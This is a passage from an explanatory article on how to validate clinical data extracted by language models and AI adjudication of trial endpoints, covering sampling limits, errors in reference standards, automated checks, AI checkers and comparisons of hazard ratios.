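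F1 gives missed cases and false positives equal weight. A system with 95% precision and 85% sensitivity scores 0.90, and so does one with 85% precision and 95% sensitivity. If error rates are equal in both groups, the second system would distort a risk ratio more because it produces more false positives. A researcher planning to estimate a risk ratio therefore needs the system's precision and sensitivity, not only its F1.

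### Results for prostate cancer and 14 other comparisons

In May 2026, Ward, Qian and colleagues presented *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, which applied VALID to data on 373,524 American patients. Language models had extracted when each patient's cancer was diagnosed, when it spread and whether it had become castration-resistant, meaning it kept growing even though treatment had cut off the hormones it normally depends on.

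To check the accuracy of each variable, pairs of abstractors read test sets of 349 to 500 patients. The AI's F1 score was 2.10% below the abstractors' for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.11% below for the spread of the disease and its date, and 0.52% below for castration resistance. *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026) gives these gaps as percentage points. Ward and colleagues' conference abstract gives the gaps but not the scores, so readers can't tell how accurate the AI's data are. An AI two points below abstractors who score 97% produces fairly clean data, but if the abstractors score only 80%, the same gap means about a fifth of the AI's answers may be wrong.

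*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model*, by Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, covers 13,901 patients in the United Kingdom. Two people abstracted the records of 587 of them. The model's F1 scores were within 2.6 percentage points of the abstractors' for the date of diagnosis and within 2.3 for the date of spread. The study counted a date as correct if it fell within 30 days, which is reasonable for studying survival over several years but would be too loose for studying complications in the month after an operation.

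Both teams also compared survival in the AI-made data with survival in human-abstracted data:

| Patients with castration-resistant cancer | Median survival in AI-made data, months | Median survival in human-abstracted data, months |
|---|---|---|
| US, hormone-blocking drug (ARPI) as first treatment | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitor as second treatment | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
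| UK, ARPI, counted from the cancer's spread | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane chemotherapy, counted from the cancer's spread | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

Hankinson, a clinical director at Flatiron, calls the American results "statistically comparable" and "clinically interchangeable". The first row gives some reason for doubt. The two margins of error overlap slightly, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the two datasets held separate groups of patients, the margins would imply a true difference of roughly 0.1 to 1.7 months. If they share patients, chance is even less likely. So the AI-made data probably do show slightly longer survival, either because of extraction errors or because the datasets include somewhat different patients.

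A difference of 0.9 months is small compared with two years of survival, and many studies could ignore it. It matters more if a drug company uses these patients as the comparison group for a new drug, which is one of the uses Hankinson mentions. If the drug prolongs life by two months, overestimating the comparison group's survival by 0.9 months would hide nearly half of the benefit. For PARP inhibitors, the medians are almost the same, but the margins of error are so wide that the true figures could differ by two months in either direction.

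Progression-free survival is a harder test because it measures the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, so the AI must find the right date among the many in a patient's record. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) compared the dates found by a language model with those found by abstractors in 14 types of cancer. *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) reports that the model was based on Anthropic's Claude and that its survival estimates were nearly identical to the abstractors'. Flatiron Health also announced that the model's F1 scores were similar to the abstractors'. The range of cancers makes the result harder to attribute to one well-organised type of record, but *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (Clinical Research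 News, 2025) gives no figures for the individual cancers.

Survival curves can match even when the individual records do not. If the AI dates progression too early in some patients and too late in others, the errors can cancel out in the median. Comparing overall survival is an even weaker test if both datasets take the date of death from the same source, because the AI can then make errors only in selecting patients and setting the start date. A stricter test would be to check whether the difference between two treatments is the same in both datasets, since this would reveal errors that affect one treatment more than the other.

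### What a sample of 500 records can miss

Suppose two abstractors check 500 records and find no case of a particular serious mistake, such as the AI recording a father's cancer as the patient's own. If the true rate of the mistake is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^500, which is still about 5% when r is 0.6%. The sample therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. In a dataset of 373,524 patients, a 0.6% rate would mean about 2,200 wrong records. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, roughly 3/n after n records without an error.

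Sensitivity is even harder to measure for rare conditions, because only patients who have the condition count towards it. The table is based on a hypothetical AI that finds 80% of the true cases in a sample of 500.

| Share of patients with the condition | Cases in the sample | Cases the AI finds | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 10% | 50 | 40 | 66–90% |
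| 2% | 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 28–99% |

Ten cases are too few to show whether a system misses more than half of all cases or almost none. Reviewing ten times as many records would narrow the confidence interval to 71–87%, but at the pace of the bowel disease study, two readers would need more than 1,500 hours to review the records of those 5,000 patients.

The usual sample-size formula is designed to estimate overall accuracy, so it does not ensure enough cases to test rare variables. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* used an expected accuracy of 80% and a target margin of error of 6 points, which required 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06², or 171 cases for each section. The actual margins were smaller than planned, but 171 summaries would contain only three or four patients with a condition that affects 2% of people. Neuse and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 38 patients and excluded variables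 with fewer than four entries. This made their accuracy figure more stable but left the rare variables without any useful test.

Splitting the sample by treatment reduces the numbers again. In the earlier example of the useless drug, the AI found 80% of the real heart attacks in the control arm and 60% in the treated arm. This difference alone would make the drug appear to prevent a quarter of heart attacks, and false positives in both arms reduced the apparent benefit to a fifth. A random sample of 500 patients from that trial would contain about 25 heart attacks in each arm. The AI would find about 20 among controls and 15 among treated patients, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. So carefully reviewing 500 records would, more often than not, give no clear evidence of an error large enough to make a useless drug look effective.

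Researchers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they oversample small or doubtful groups and then weight the results to match the whole dataset, as stratified audits do. They still have to include some records that the AI confidently left unmarked, because unexpected mistakes will probably be there.

### Mistakes in the human standard

When an AI and a human reader disagree, the human is sometimes wrong. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025) at the University of Kentucky compared a language model's answers with an expert-annotated dataset in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*. The model identified several annotation errors that the manual review had missed. An ordinary accuracy calculation would have counted each of these disagreements as the model's error.

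Zhong, Porto and colleagues studied such disagreements more systematically in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026). They had 22 models extract eight facts from 2,416 reports on operations to remove blood clots after a stroke. Hospital staff without formal clinical training provided the reference labels, although physicians had instructed them and many had years of experience. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an accuracy of 94.8% against these labels.

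The team then drew 20 disagreements for each of the eight facts and asked six people to settle them. Two senior stroke physicians had 0.7 of a vote each, and four medical students had between 0.1 and 0.4, so the physicians could outvote all the students together when they agreed with each other. The model did better than the hospital staff on seven of the eight facts when both were compared with the panel's answers.

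This is good evidence that the labels contained mistakes, but it does not give the model's true accuracy. The panel saw only records on which the model and the staff disagreed, so mistakes they shared were still counted as correct. Some disagreements also arose without either side making a mistake, because the staff could consult tables with details missing from the reports, while the model had only the reports. To allow for this, Zhong and colleagues scored the other models only on questions that the best model had answered. That removed questions with no answer in the text, but it may also have removed some of the hardest ones.

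Errors in the reference standard can make an AI look worse or better than it is. Suppose the AI and the human reader each get a yes-or-no question wrong in 5% of records. If they never make a mistake on the same record, they disagree in 10%, and the AI appears to be 90% accurate instead of 95%. If both are wrong on the same 3% of records, they disagree in only 4%, and the AI appears to be 96% accurate. Shared mistakes are likely where a note is confusingly worded, which is also where a reliable standard would be most useful.

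The bowel disease study shows that a single human reader can be far from a reliable standard. Four clinicians (three doctors in training and a medical student) each extracted data from ten patients' records by hand and from another ten by correcting the output of MedGemma, an open model from Google. They got 142 of 207 entries (68%) right by hand and 185 of 207 (89%) right when correcting the AI's draft, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The gain was largest for facts scattered over several notes. MedGemma alone extracted nothing for three variables although the records contained answers. It averaged 69% on a somewhat different set of variables, so the clinicians evidently corrected its drafts rather than simply approving them.

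These accuracies depend on a standard that one experienced clinician created with access to the full records. Neuse and colleagues tested it against independent raters, who agreed with each other in 70% of cases. The standard matched the raters in 81% of the cases where they agreed. Some entries counted as mistakes may therefore have been right. The advantage of working with the AI is less doubtful than either accuracy, because the same standard applied to both methods.

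The study supports building a dataset by having clinicians correct an AI's draft, but the corrected data are a poor reference standard for the same AI. If a clinician overlooks a mistake in the draft, it stays in the corrected version and matches the AI's answer. To measure the AI's errors, someone still has to read the records without its help.

### When people and AI trust the same mistaken note

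Comparing AI-made data with human review tests only whether the data match the notes, so it cannot detect errors in the notes themselves. Suppose a doctor misreads an old letter and writes "history of heart attack", and later doctors copy the phrase into their own notes. Two abstractors and the AI will each follow the notes correctly and record a heart attack, so they will agree completely even though the patient never had one. Adding a third reader or a larger sample would not reveal the error.

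*Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test in which researchers added a spelling mistake, an ambiguity or contradiction, and a gap to each of 40 invented doctors' letters. The spelling mistakes did not affect the language model's accuracy, but the contradictions and especially the gaps lowered it substantially. A careful person could have noticed many of these faults, but would have no such warning if the same false statement appeared in every note.

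People and AI can also make the same error because they follow the same rule. In Flatiron's comparison of 14 cancers, a cancer counted as having progressed only if the treating clinician's notes confirmed it. Hankinson describes later work on prostate cancer that also counted a rising level of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to follow the disease. Depending on the stage of treatment, between 20% and 36% of patients had at least one progression event that showed only in their PSA values. Under the earlier rule, an AI and an abstractor would have agreed with each other because both would have left these events out. Some of these events may not be real worsening, since only 23–33% of them were followed by a change of treatment or death, compared with 41–57% of the events that clinicians had documented.

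Researchers can detect these kinds of errors only by checking the data against a source that does not depend on the notes, such as laboratory values, the original scan or a death register.

### Checks that need no answer key

A computer can detect some mistakes without anyone reading the record, because the data contradict themselves or what doctors know about a disease. It can check all 373,524 patients for a treatment dated before birth, a clinic visit after death or a cancer recorded as spreading before it began, and count how often an unusual combination occurs. These automated checks are in the second part of VALID. Because they cover every patient, they make up for one weakness of the 500-record sample.

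Lhoste and colleagues give an example from the British data. Surgeons rarely remove the prostate if the cancer has spread by diagnosis. The AI-made data showed this operation in 0.3% of such patients, compared with 15.2% of patients whose cancer was diagnosed at an earlier stage and spread later. If the AI had often confused the two groups, the first figure would probably have been much higher. The check would not have detected it if the AI had missed one operation in five, because both percentages would still have looked sensible.

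In the American data, Ward and colleagues counted patients who received more than one course of drug treatment for cancer that had spread but still responded to hormone treatment. The share was 3.3% higher in the AI-made data than in the abstracted data. This may be because the AI sometimes recorded castration resistance too late, so that the next drug appeared to belong to the earlier stage. The count cannot confirm this, but the team can use it to choose which records to read.

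The emergency stroke study *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* measured how much such rules improve accuracy. A small language model extracted the data with 64.9% accuracy. Rule-based checks raised this to 74.8%, removing a little over a quarter of the errors. Most of the remaining errors were presumably wrong values that broke no rule, such as a blood pressure of 150 where the note had 130. An automated comparison with relevant passages in the source text then raised accuracy to 86.0%. Finally, clinicians reviewed the entries that the system had flagged, which raised it to 97.0%.

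Researchers can also compare clinical notes with the tables in the same hospital's records. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tests AI systems that pick out statements in a long note, work out what period each one refers to and look for matching entries in the tables. A mismatch proves that there is an error, but not whether it is in the note or the table. This method can expose some of the mistaken notes that abstractors and AI would both accept. The evaluation also relied partly on AI, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the systems' findings matched those of experts. People reviewed some of its decisions, and the researchers used GPT-5 as a further check.

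An automated check can cause errors if researchers delete every record it flags, because some flagged records may describe real but unusual patients. For example, a few people do have their prostate removed after the cancer has spread. If such patients are more common in one treatment group, deleting their records changes the comparison.

### A second AI as the checker

Because human review is slow, researchers have tried having another AI do the checking, or the same one in a new conversation. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model and scoping review protocol*, tested this in autumn 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A human reviewer had extracted their data for a literature review from ten documents on health and urban planning, not from patient records. The team planted 39 errors in the table of extracted data, including wrong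 publication dates, sentences that belonged to a different document and entries in the wrong column. They then gave the model the documents, the table and instructions to compare them carefully, and it found two of the 39 errors.

The planted errors showed that the model was not a capable checker, but a researcher who had seen only its earlier feedback on the table without them might have concluded that it was. That feedback included some useful suggestions, such as small corrections to the citation details. Researchers can test any checker, human or AI, with little effort by planting errors in their own data.

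Newer models have done far better at finding flaws in manuscripts. The 2026 preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* builds on a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers assessed three clinical trial reports. Researchers had planted methodological errors in the reports, such as faulty randomisation of patients. According to the Polish news site Geekweek, the human reviewers found 27% of these errors. Of the 15 language models in the new test, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half. In a further test on 58 trials published in 2026, most too recent for the models to have seen in training, the best result was 99%.

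The comparison with people is not quite fair, because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every mistake, and some may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. The models also flagged problems in 14–29% of cases where the researchers had planted no errors. Some of these problems may have been real, since published papers contain flaws of their own.

The gap between 2 out of 39 and 96% reflects two years of progress in AI, but the tasks are also very different. Anyone who knows how a trial should work can see a faulty randomisation procedure in the manuscript itself, and language models have learned a great deal about how trials should work from their training text. An extraction error usually looks normal. "Left leg: yes" is a sensible entry, and the checker can discover that the note says "right leg" only by finding the sentence and comparing the two. The checker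 must do this for every cell, often with hundreds of pages of notes. The older test also presented five documents at once, and choosing the correct column for a passage was partly a matter of judgment. A 2026 model would very probably find more than two of the 39 errors, but its success with manuscripts does not show how many it would find in patient records.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a large dataset than in a manuscript. Suppose a checker found 96% of wrong entries and raised a false alarm on 14% of correct ones, the best figures from the manuscript test. Among 10,000 entries, of which 200 were wrong, it would flag 192 wrong entries and 1,372 correct ones. People would have to read 1,564 entries, of which about one in eight would be a real error. That is still much less work than reading all 10,000. But if the researchers let the checker change entries without human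 review, it could introduce more errors than it removed.

The number of errors caught also depends on which model does the checking. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning and gave three leading models the same instructions. The models' detection rates differed by about 50 percentage points. A checker that resembles the model that extracted the data may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way and approve the mistake. A checker from a different developer may reduce this risk, but it will still accept a false statement that a doctor wrote clearly in the notes.

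## Checking AI labels against outcomes judged in clinical trials

Large drug trials already pay physicians to review every suspected heart attack, stroke or death, and they keep the decisions on file. An AI system can process the same documents years later, and researchers can compare its answers with the physicians' patient by patient. These decisions are a better standard for checking the AI than most reviews of hospital records, because the investigators wrote the definitions in advance, collected documents for each event and did not tell the physicians which treatment each patient received. Researchers can also calculate the trial's result from the AI's labels and see whether it changes. This second test can prove little, although it may seem more important than comparing individual answers.

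### How an adjudication committee decides

*Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) describes the committee that judged outcomes in ADVANCE, a trial of blood pressure and blood sugar treatment in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. An event counted as a heart attack if autopsy findings established it or if it met two of three criteria: typical symptoms lasting at least 15 minutes, diagnostic changes on an electrocardiogram, and raised blood markers of heart damage. When a local doctor suspected an event, the hospital sent in a form with supporting documents, such as electrocardiograms, laboratory reports, brain scans and death certificates. Specialists then confirmed the diagnosis or replaced it with another.

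*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) covers seven trials. In these trials, two experts independently reviewed each set of documents. If they disagreed, the whole committee discussed the case, and its chair broke any tie.

Reviewers who don't know which patients received the drug cannot favour it. They still make mistakes, but these should be about equally common in both arms unless the drug changes what the documents contain. An AI system that receives only the reviewers' documents is blinded in the same way, but one that processes the full hospital record may find the drug's name there.

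The answer key covers only events that somebody suspected. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* describes how the databases of nine trials of a diabetes drug were searched for medical terms that might point to an unreported event. In ADVANCE, this kind of search and the committee's corrections together added only three nonfatal heart attacks to the 306 that the committee confirmed from local reports, and four nonfatal strokes to the 419. The effect on deaths was larger, as the committee classified 95 deaths as cardiovascular that local doctors had attributed to other or unknown causes. Because the key omits heart attacks that nobody suspected, testing an AI system against it cannot show whether the system would find such cases in ordinary hospital records.

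### Auto-MACE and ADAPT-CEC

Auto-MACE uses OpenAI's o1-mini to judge events and a second model, trained on events that physicians had already judged, to rate confidence in those judgments. Marti-Castellote and colleagues tested Auto-MACE on the PARADISE-MI trial, which compared sacubitril/valsartan with ramipril in 5,661 patients whose heart attack had weakened the heart's pumping or caused congestion in the lungs.

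| Suspected event | Number | Judged with confidence | Agreement with committee when confident | Agreement on all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 455 | 69% | 97% | 86% |
| Heart attack | 659 | 46% | 89% | 76% |
| Stroke | 167 | 81% | 88% | 84% |

These figures imply that Auto-MACE agreed with the committee on only about 60–65% of the events it judged without confidence, which included more than half of the suspected heart attacks. Marti-Castellote and colleagues then calculated the drug's hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined. It was 0.91 (0.78–1.07) with the AI's labels and 0.90 (0.77–1.05) with the committee's.

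In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system built on one trial works on another. They developed their system, ADAPT-CEC, on heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug. They then applied it to EUCLID, which compared two anti-clotting drugs in people with narrowed leg arteries. The system received 20 suspected EUCLID events for each outcome so that it could adapt to the new definitions. It also had to judge bleeding and cardiovascular death, which it had not learned from the first trial.

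The table compares the committee's decisions with the results of three ways of using AI. An endpoint is an event that counts towards the trial's main result, here a cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke.

| Who judged the events | Endpoints classified correctly | Non-endpoints classified correctly | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | (standard) | (standard) | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
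| ADAPT-CEC, with people judging the least certain 30% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| GPT-4.0 alone | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) |

GPT-4.0 missed almost one endpoint in four, and ADAPT-CEC alone missed about one in seven. The very high figures for non-endpoints should be read with some caution, because Vemulapalli and colleagues describe the sample as 13,885 suspected events, but 13,885 is also the number of patients in EUCLID. If the percentages count patients, most of the non-endpoints were people who never had an event to judge. Individual outcomes were harder to classify. Even with human help, the F1 score was 0.80 for heart attacks and 0.82 for strokes, compared with 0.94 for cardiovascular deaths.

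### What a matching hazard ratio proves

Vemulapalli and colleagues conclude that ADAPT-CEC, with or without human help, can replicate EUCLID's treatment effect. But the committee's own data showed no clear difference between the two drugs, and that result is easy to reproduce even with inaccurate labels. GPT-4.0 missed nearly a quarter of the endpoints and still produced a ratio close to 1. Tossing a coin for each file would probably also produce a ratio close to 1, because it would discard about half of the events in each arm.

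PARADISE-MI is only a slightly harder test. The committee's ratio of 0.90 suggests a small benefit, but its margin of error includes 1. If the AI's mistakes had made that benefit look a third smaller, the ratio would have been 0.93, which most readers would still call similar to 0.90.

The next table applies four kinds of labelling to two imaginary trials. Each trial has 10,000 patients per arm and 1,000 real events in the control arm. The drug does nothing in one trial and halves the number of events in the other.

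| AI's errors | Risk ratio if the drug does nothing | Risk ratio if the drug halves events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Misses 25% of real events in both arms | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accepts 200 false events in each arm | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Misses 25% of real events in the treated arm only | 0.75 | 0.38 |

A trial of an ineffective drug is quite a good test for errors that differ between the arms, because any sizeable shift in the risk ratio away from 1 must come from those errors or from chance. Detecting false events that fall equally on both arms requires a trial with a large known effect. Events missed equally in both arms leave the ratio unchanged in either trial, but they shrink the absolute benefit. In the trial of the effective drug, the difference in risk falls from 5 percentage points to 3.75, so doctors would think they had to treat 27 patients to prevent one event, when the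 true number is 20.

Researchers can find all these errors more directly by calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm. This needs no extra reading, because the trial has the committee's decisions and, once it ends, the list of who received which drug.

EUCLID shows why separate sensitivity figures for each arm matter. In the same patients, the hazard ratio was 1.02 with the committee's labels and 0.98 with ADAPT-CEC's. Leaving false events aside, a sensitivity of about 85% in one arm and 88% in the other would be enough to cause that difference. The margin of error on the committee's hazard ratio implies roughly 800 endpoints in each arm, so a 3-point gap in sensitivity could be due to chance. It could also be a real difference in how the system handles patients on the two drugs, and the hazard ratios alone aren't enough to tell which.

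DELIVER, a trial of dapagliflozin in heart failure, provides a better test because the drug clearly worked. According to *DELIVER*, a summary of the trial, 16.4% of patients on the drug and 19.5% on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or had worsening heart failure, a hazard ratio of 0.82 (0.73–0.92). In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried automated adjudication on one multicentre trial. In *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, a related team, Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues, then built a new model from hospital admissions in three international trials and tested it on DELIVER. The hazard ratio for heart failure admissions was 0.76 (0.66–0.88) with the AI's labels and 0.77 (0.67–0.89) with the committee's.

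This is stronger evidence than the results from PARADISE-MI and EUCLID, because many false events would have moved the ratio towards 1. The AI agreed with the committee on 83% of the suspected admissions. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, a review, reports that there were 1,597 suspected admissions and that the AI's sensitivity was 88%. Even so, the matching ratios show that the AI judged the admissions well only if a much cruder method would have produced a different ratio.

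### What happens if nobody adjudicates

The crudest method is to accept every event that local doctors report. Hata and colleagues tested this method in ADVANCE by calculating the effects with and without the committee's review. Local doctors reported at least one main outcome in 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed these outcomes in 2,077 of them (85%) and added another 48 participants.

| Treatment in ADVANCE | Reduction in risk, local reports | Reduction in risk, committee's decisions |
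|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure lowering | 8% (−1 to 15) | 9% (0 to 17) |
| Intensive blood sugar control | 8% (1 to 15) | 10% (2 to 18) |

So a program that approved every report would have come within two percentage points of the committee's result. It would have agreed with the committee on 77% of the reported heart attacks, 73% of the strokes and 92% of the cardiovascular deaths. Auto-MACE's agreement on all events in PARADISE-MI was 76%, 84% and 86%, respectively. The comparison is rough, since doctors in one trial may report far more doubtful events than doctors in another, and approving everything would then do worse. But an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate a program that approved everything would have reached on the same files.

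In the blood sugar trial, patients and local doctors knew who was receiving intensive treatment, but the committee did not. If that knowledge had strongly influenced the doctors' reports, the committee's decisions should have changed the estimated treatment effect, and they barely did. However, the committee could see each local diagnosis while making its own decision. Its members may have accepted some diagnoses they would not have reached on their own, as can happen when reviewers are shown an AI's answer.

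Committees can matter more in other trials. Hata and colleagues cite PURSUIT, which studied an anti-clotting drug in patients with acute coronary syndromes, meaning a heart attack or the threat of one. The drug's estimated effect differed importantly depending on whether researchers counted the heart attacks confirmed by the committee or the unadjudicated ones. New heart attacks are harder to diagnose in such patients. A trial like this would be the most informative test for an AI adjudicator, because accepting every reported heart attack would give the wrong estimate of the drug's effect.

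### How far the committee can be trusted

Across the seven trials studied by Wandel and colleagues, committees confirmed 88–99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62–88% of reported heart failure admissions. Patients mostly did no better after a rejected admission than after a confirmed one, which suggests that the rejected admissions were generally neither minor nor mistaken. In PARADIGM-HF, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed first admission and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients who had no such admission. The clearest exception was ASTRONAUT, where 30.0% died after a confirmed admission and 18.9% after a rejected one, but the lower figure is based on 18 deaths.

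Similar mortality doesn't prove that the rejected admissions were really for heart failure, because people with heart failure who go to hospital for any reason are more likely to die. The reasons for rejection are better evidence. In PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of the rejected cases lacked the documents needed to establish the required symptoms, signs and treatment, so many of these patients may have had heart failure that the hospital documented badly.

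In that trial the rejections also affected the conclusion. The result was borderline with the committee's decisions and nominally positive with the local doctors' reports. For most of the other comparisons, the hazard ratio was similar whichever source was used, although the two sets of ratios matched less closely for heart failure admissions alone than for admissions and cardiovascular deaths combined. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, and a sponsor could save a lot of money by doing without committees. But that financial interest would not easily explain the mortality figures.

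An AI system that learns from a committee's decisions will probably learn to reject poorly documented admissions, as the committee does. Each of these rejections then counts as correct when the system is checked against the committee. This would do little harm when comparing two trial arms with equally good documents, but the same system could badly undercount heart failure in ordinary hospital records, where nobody has collected documents to meet a trial's criteria.

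Two committees can also disagree. After feedback from the US Food and Drug Administration, the drug company Merck paid for a second review of TECOS, a trial of its diabetes drug sitagliptin in 14,671 patients. Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022) report the outcome in *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*. The second committee knew neither the treatments nor the first committee's decisions. Both judged 998 suspected heart failure admissions:

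| | Second committee: heart failure | Second committee: not heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| First committee: heart failure | 590 | 102 |
| First committee: not heart failure | 71 | 235 |

The two reviews in TECOS agreed on 825 admissions, or 82.7%. The hazard ratio for heart failure admissions changed from 1.00 (0.83–1.20) to 0.94 (0.78–1.13). Some of the disagreement arose because the second review took place more than five years after the first, and the second committee often had additional documents. The first committee had also used an algorithm for part of the work. In RECORD, a trial of another diabetes drug, a second review disagreed with the first in 21% of cases. Scirica and colleagues write that there is no way to determine which decision is correct when committees differ.

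The AI's 83% agreement in DELIVER is therefore about as high as the agreement between two expert committees judging the same kind of event. The disagreements in the other 17% of cases don't show that the AI was wrong every time. Nor does the similar agreement rate show that the AI is as good as a committee, since experts may disagree mainly about borderline admissions while the AI may get some obvious ones wrong. To find out, physicians would have to judge a mix of cases where the AI and the committee agreed and cases where they disagreed, without knowing which answers came from the AI.

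Claims that an AI system is better than human adjudicators depend on this kind of further review. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* makes such a claim for Fu-LLM, a model that identified deaths, hospital admissions and drug use in 1,046 accounts of telephone calls with trial participants. These facts are simpler than a diagnosis of heart failure, so a reliable answer key is easier to produce. For a disputed diagnosis, researchers would first need a standard clearly more accurate than the adjudicators.

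### Sending uncertain cases to people

Because adjudication takes so much of physicians' time, most of these teams propose dividing the work. The AI classifies every event, and each classification gets a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to match the committee's decision. Classifications with high enough scores stand, and physicians judge the remaining events.

In DELIVER, the AI was uncertain about 16% of the suspected admissions. Marti-Castellote and colleagues calculated that sending these to people would have raised agreement with the committee from 83% to 91% while cutting the committee's workload by 84%. By these figures, the AI matched the committee on only about half of the uncertain admissions, so the score was good at finding doubtful cases. The AI was also confident in about 140 of its roughly 270 disagreements with the committee, and no physician would have reviewed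 those.

The 91% is also somewhat high, because it depends on physicians giving the same answers as the original committee on every case they received. If they repeated its decisions only as often as the second TECOS committee did, agreement would be about 88%, and perhaps lower, since experts are most likely to differ on the doubtful cases.

In PARADISE-MI, the committee would have had to judge 529 of the 1,281 suspected events, or 41%. About 60 confident disagreements between the AI and the committee would have remained, more than half of them over heart attacks. In EUCLID, human review of the least certain 30% reduced the share of missed endpoints from 13.6% to 4.4%. The remaining missed endpoints would have been counted as non-events. A few dozen such errors make little difference if they are scattered evenly, but they are more dangerous if the AI confidently misjudges heart attacks in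 a particular kind of patient, such as people whose only symptom is breathlessness, and one of the drugs makes those heart attacks more common.

A language model's confident decision can be wrong even when its explanation is well argued. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models*, Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues (2025) at the drug company Eli Lilly used GPT-4 to classify deaths as cardiovascular or not. A first step extracted medical events from the patients' records, and GPT-4 then assessed the possible causes of death one by one under the committee's guidelines. Its classifications matched the experts' in 68% of cases. Another language model scored its reasoning for 100 patients at 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency and 0.96 for following the guidelines, but only 0.31 for getting the timeline right.

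Part of the problem may be the first step, extraction, which missed 29% of the relevant events in the records. GPT-4 could reason correctly from the events it was given and still reach the wrong cause of death. Newer models would probably extract more events and judge them better, but consistent reasoning would still not show that no relevant events were missed.

A confidence score is more useful if it is based on how often physicians have agreed with the AI in similar cases. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) propose such a score for deciding which drugs belong to a cancer patient's first, second or later course of treatment. The system sends clinicians the cases with the least support from past clinician decisions, then gives the clinicians' answers to the language model as precedents. The team, at the drug company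 Bristol Myers Squibb, tested the method in simulations on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

This method should work well for unusual treatment histories, which have few precedents. It is less likely to catch an unusual patient whose record looks ordinary, because the system will find many apparent precedents and no clinician will review the case. A clinician's mistake could also become a precedent and spread to similar patients.

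Some researchers avoid confident errors by having a person confirm every AI decision, as when pathologists check an AI's reading of liver biopsies in trials, but this saves less work. A safeguard that takes less work is to send physicians a random sample of the confident decisions along with the uncertain ones, without marking which are which. In PARADISE-MI, reviewing 150 of the 752 confident decisions would have added a little over a quarter to the committee's reduced workload. If 12 of the 150 were wrong, the researchers could estimate that the error rate among confident decisions was probably between 5% and 13%. They would need a larger sample to tell whether the rate differed between the two drugs.

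## Reproducing published trial results from AI-extracted records

Adjudication files exist only for trial participants. Most AI-extracted data describe ordinary hospital patients, and no committee has reviewed their heart attacks or causes of death. Researchers can still check the final result of a study built on such data by using the extracted records to imitate a trial with published results and seeing whether they reach the same answer about the drug.

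This method, trial emulation, tests the whole process from the doctor's note to the hazard ratio. But because the process has many steps, the ratio can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How trial emulation works

Researchers first translate the trial's entry criteria into facts they can find in records. KEYNOTE-189 tested whether adding the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy prolonged life in people with a common type of lung cancer that had spread. Aetion's *Emulation of the KEYNOTE-189 Trial Using Electronic Health Records*, the public registration of one attempt to imitate the trial, lists the translations. Evidence that the cancer had spread could come from diagnosis codes, a tumour registry or variables derived from physicians' notes. The researchers excluded anyone with two records of a steroid at least 60 days apart in the three months before treatment,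 and anyone whose records showed a brain metastasis in the two weeks before treatment. AI can introduce errors at this step. If a model misses a brain metastasis in a scan report, an ineligible patient is included.

The researchers then group the eligible patients by the treatment they started and follow each one from the first dose until death, the outcome here, or the last contact.

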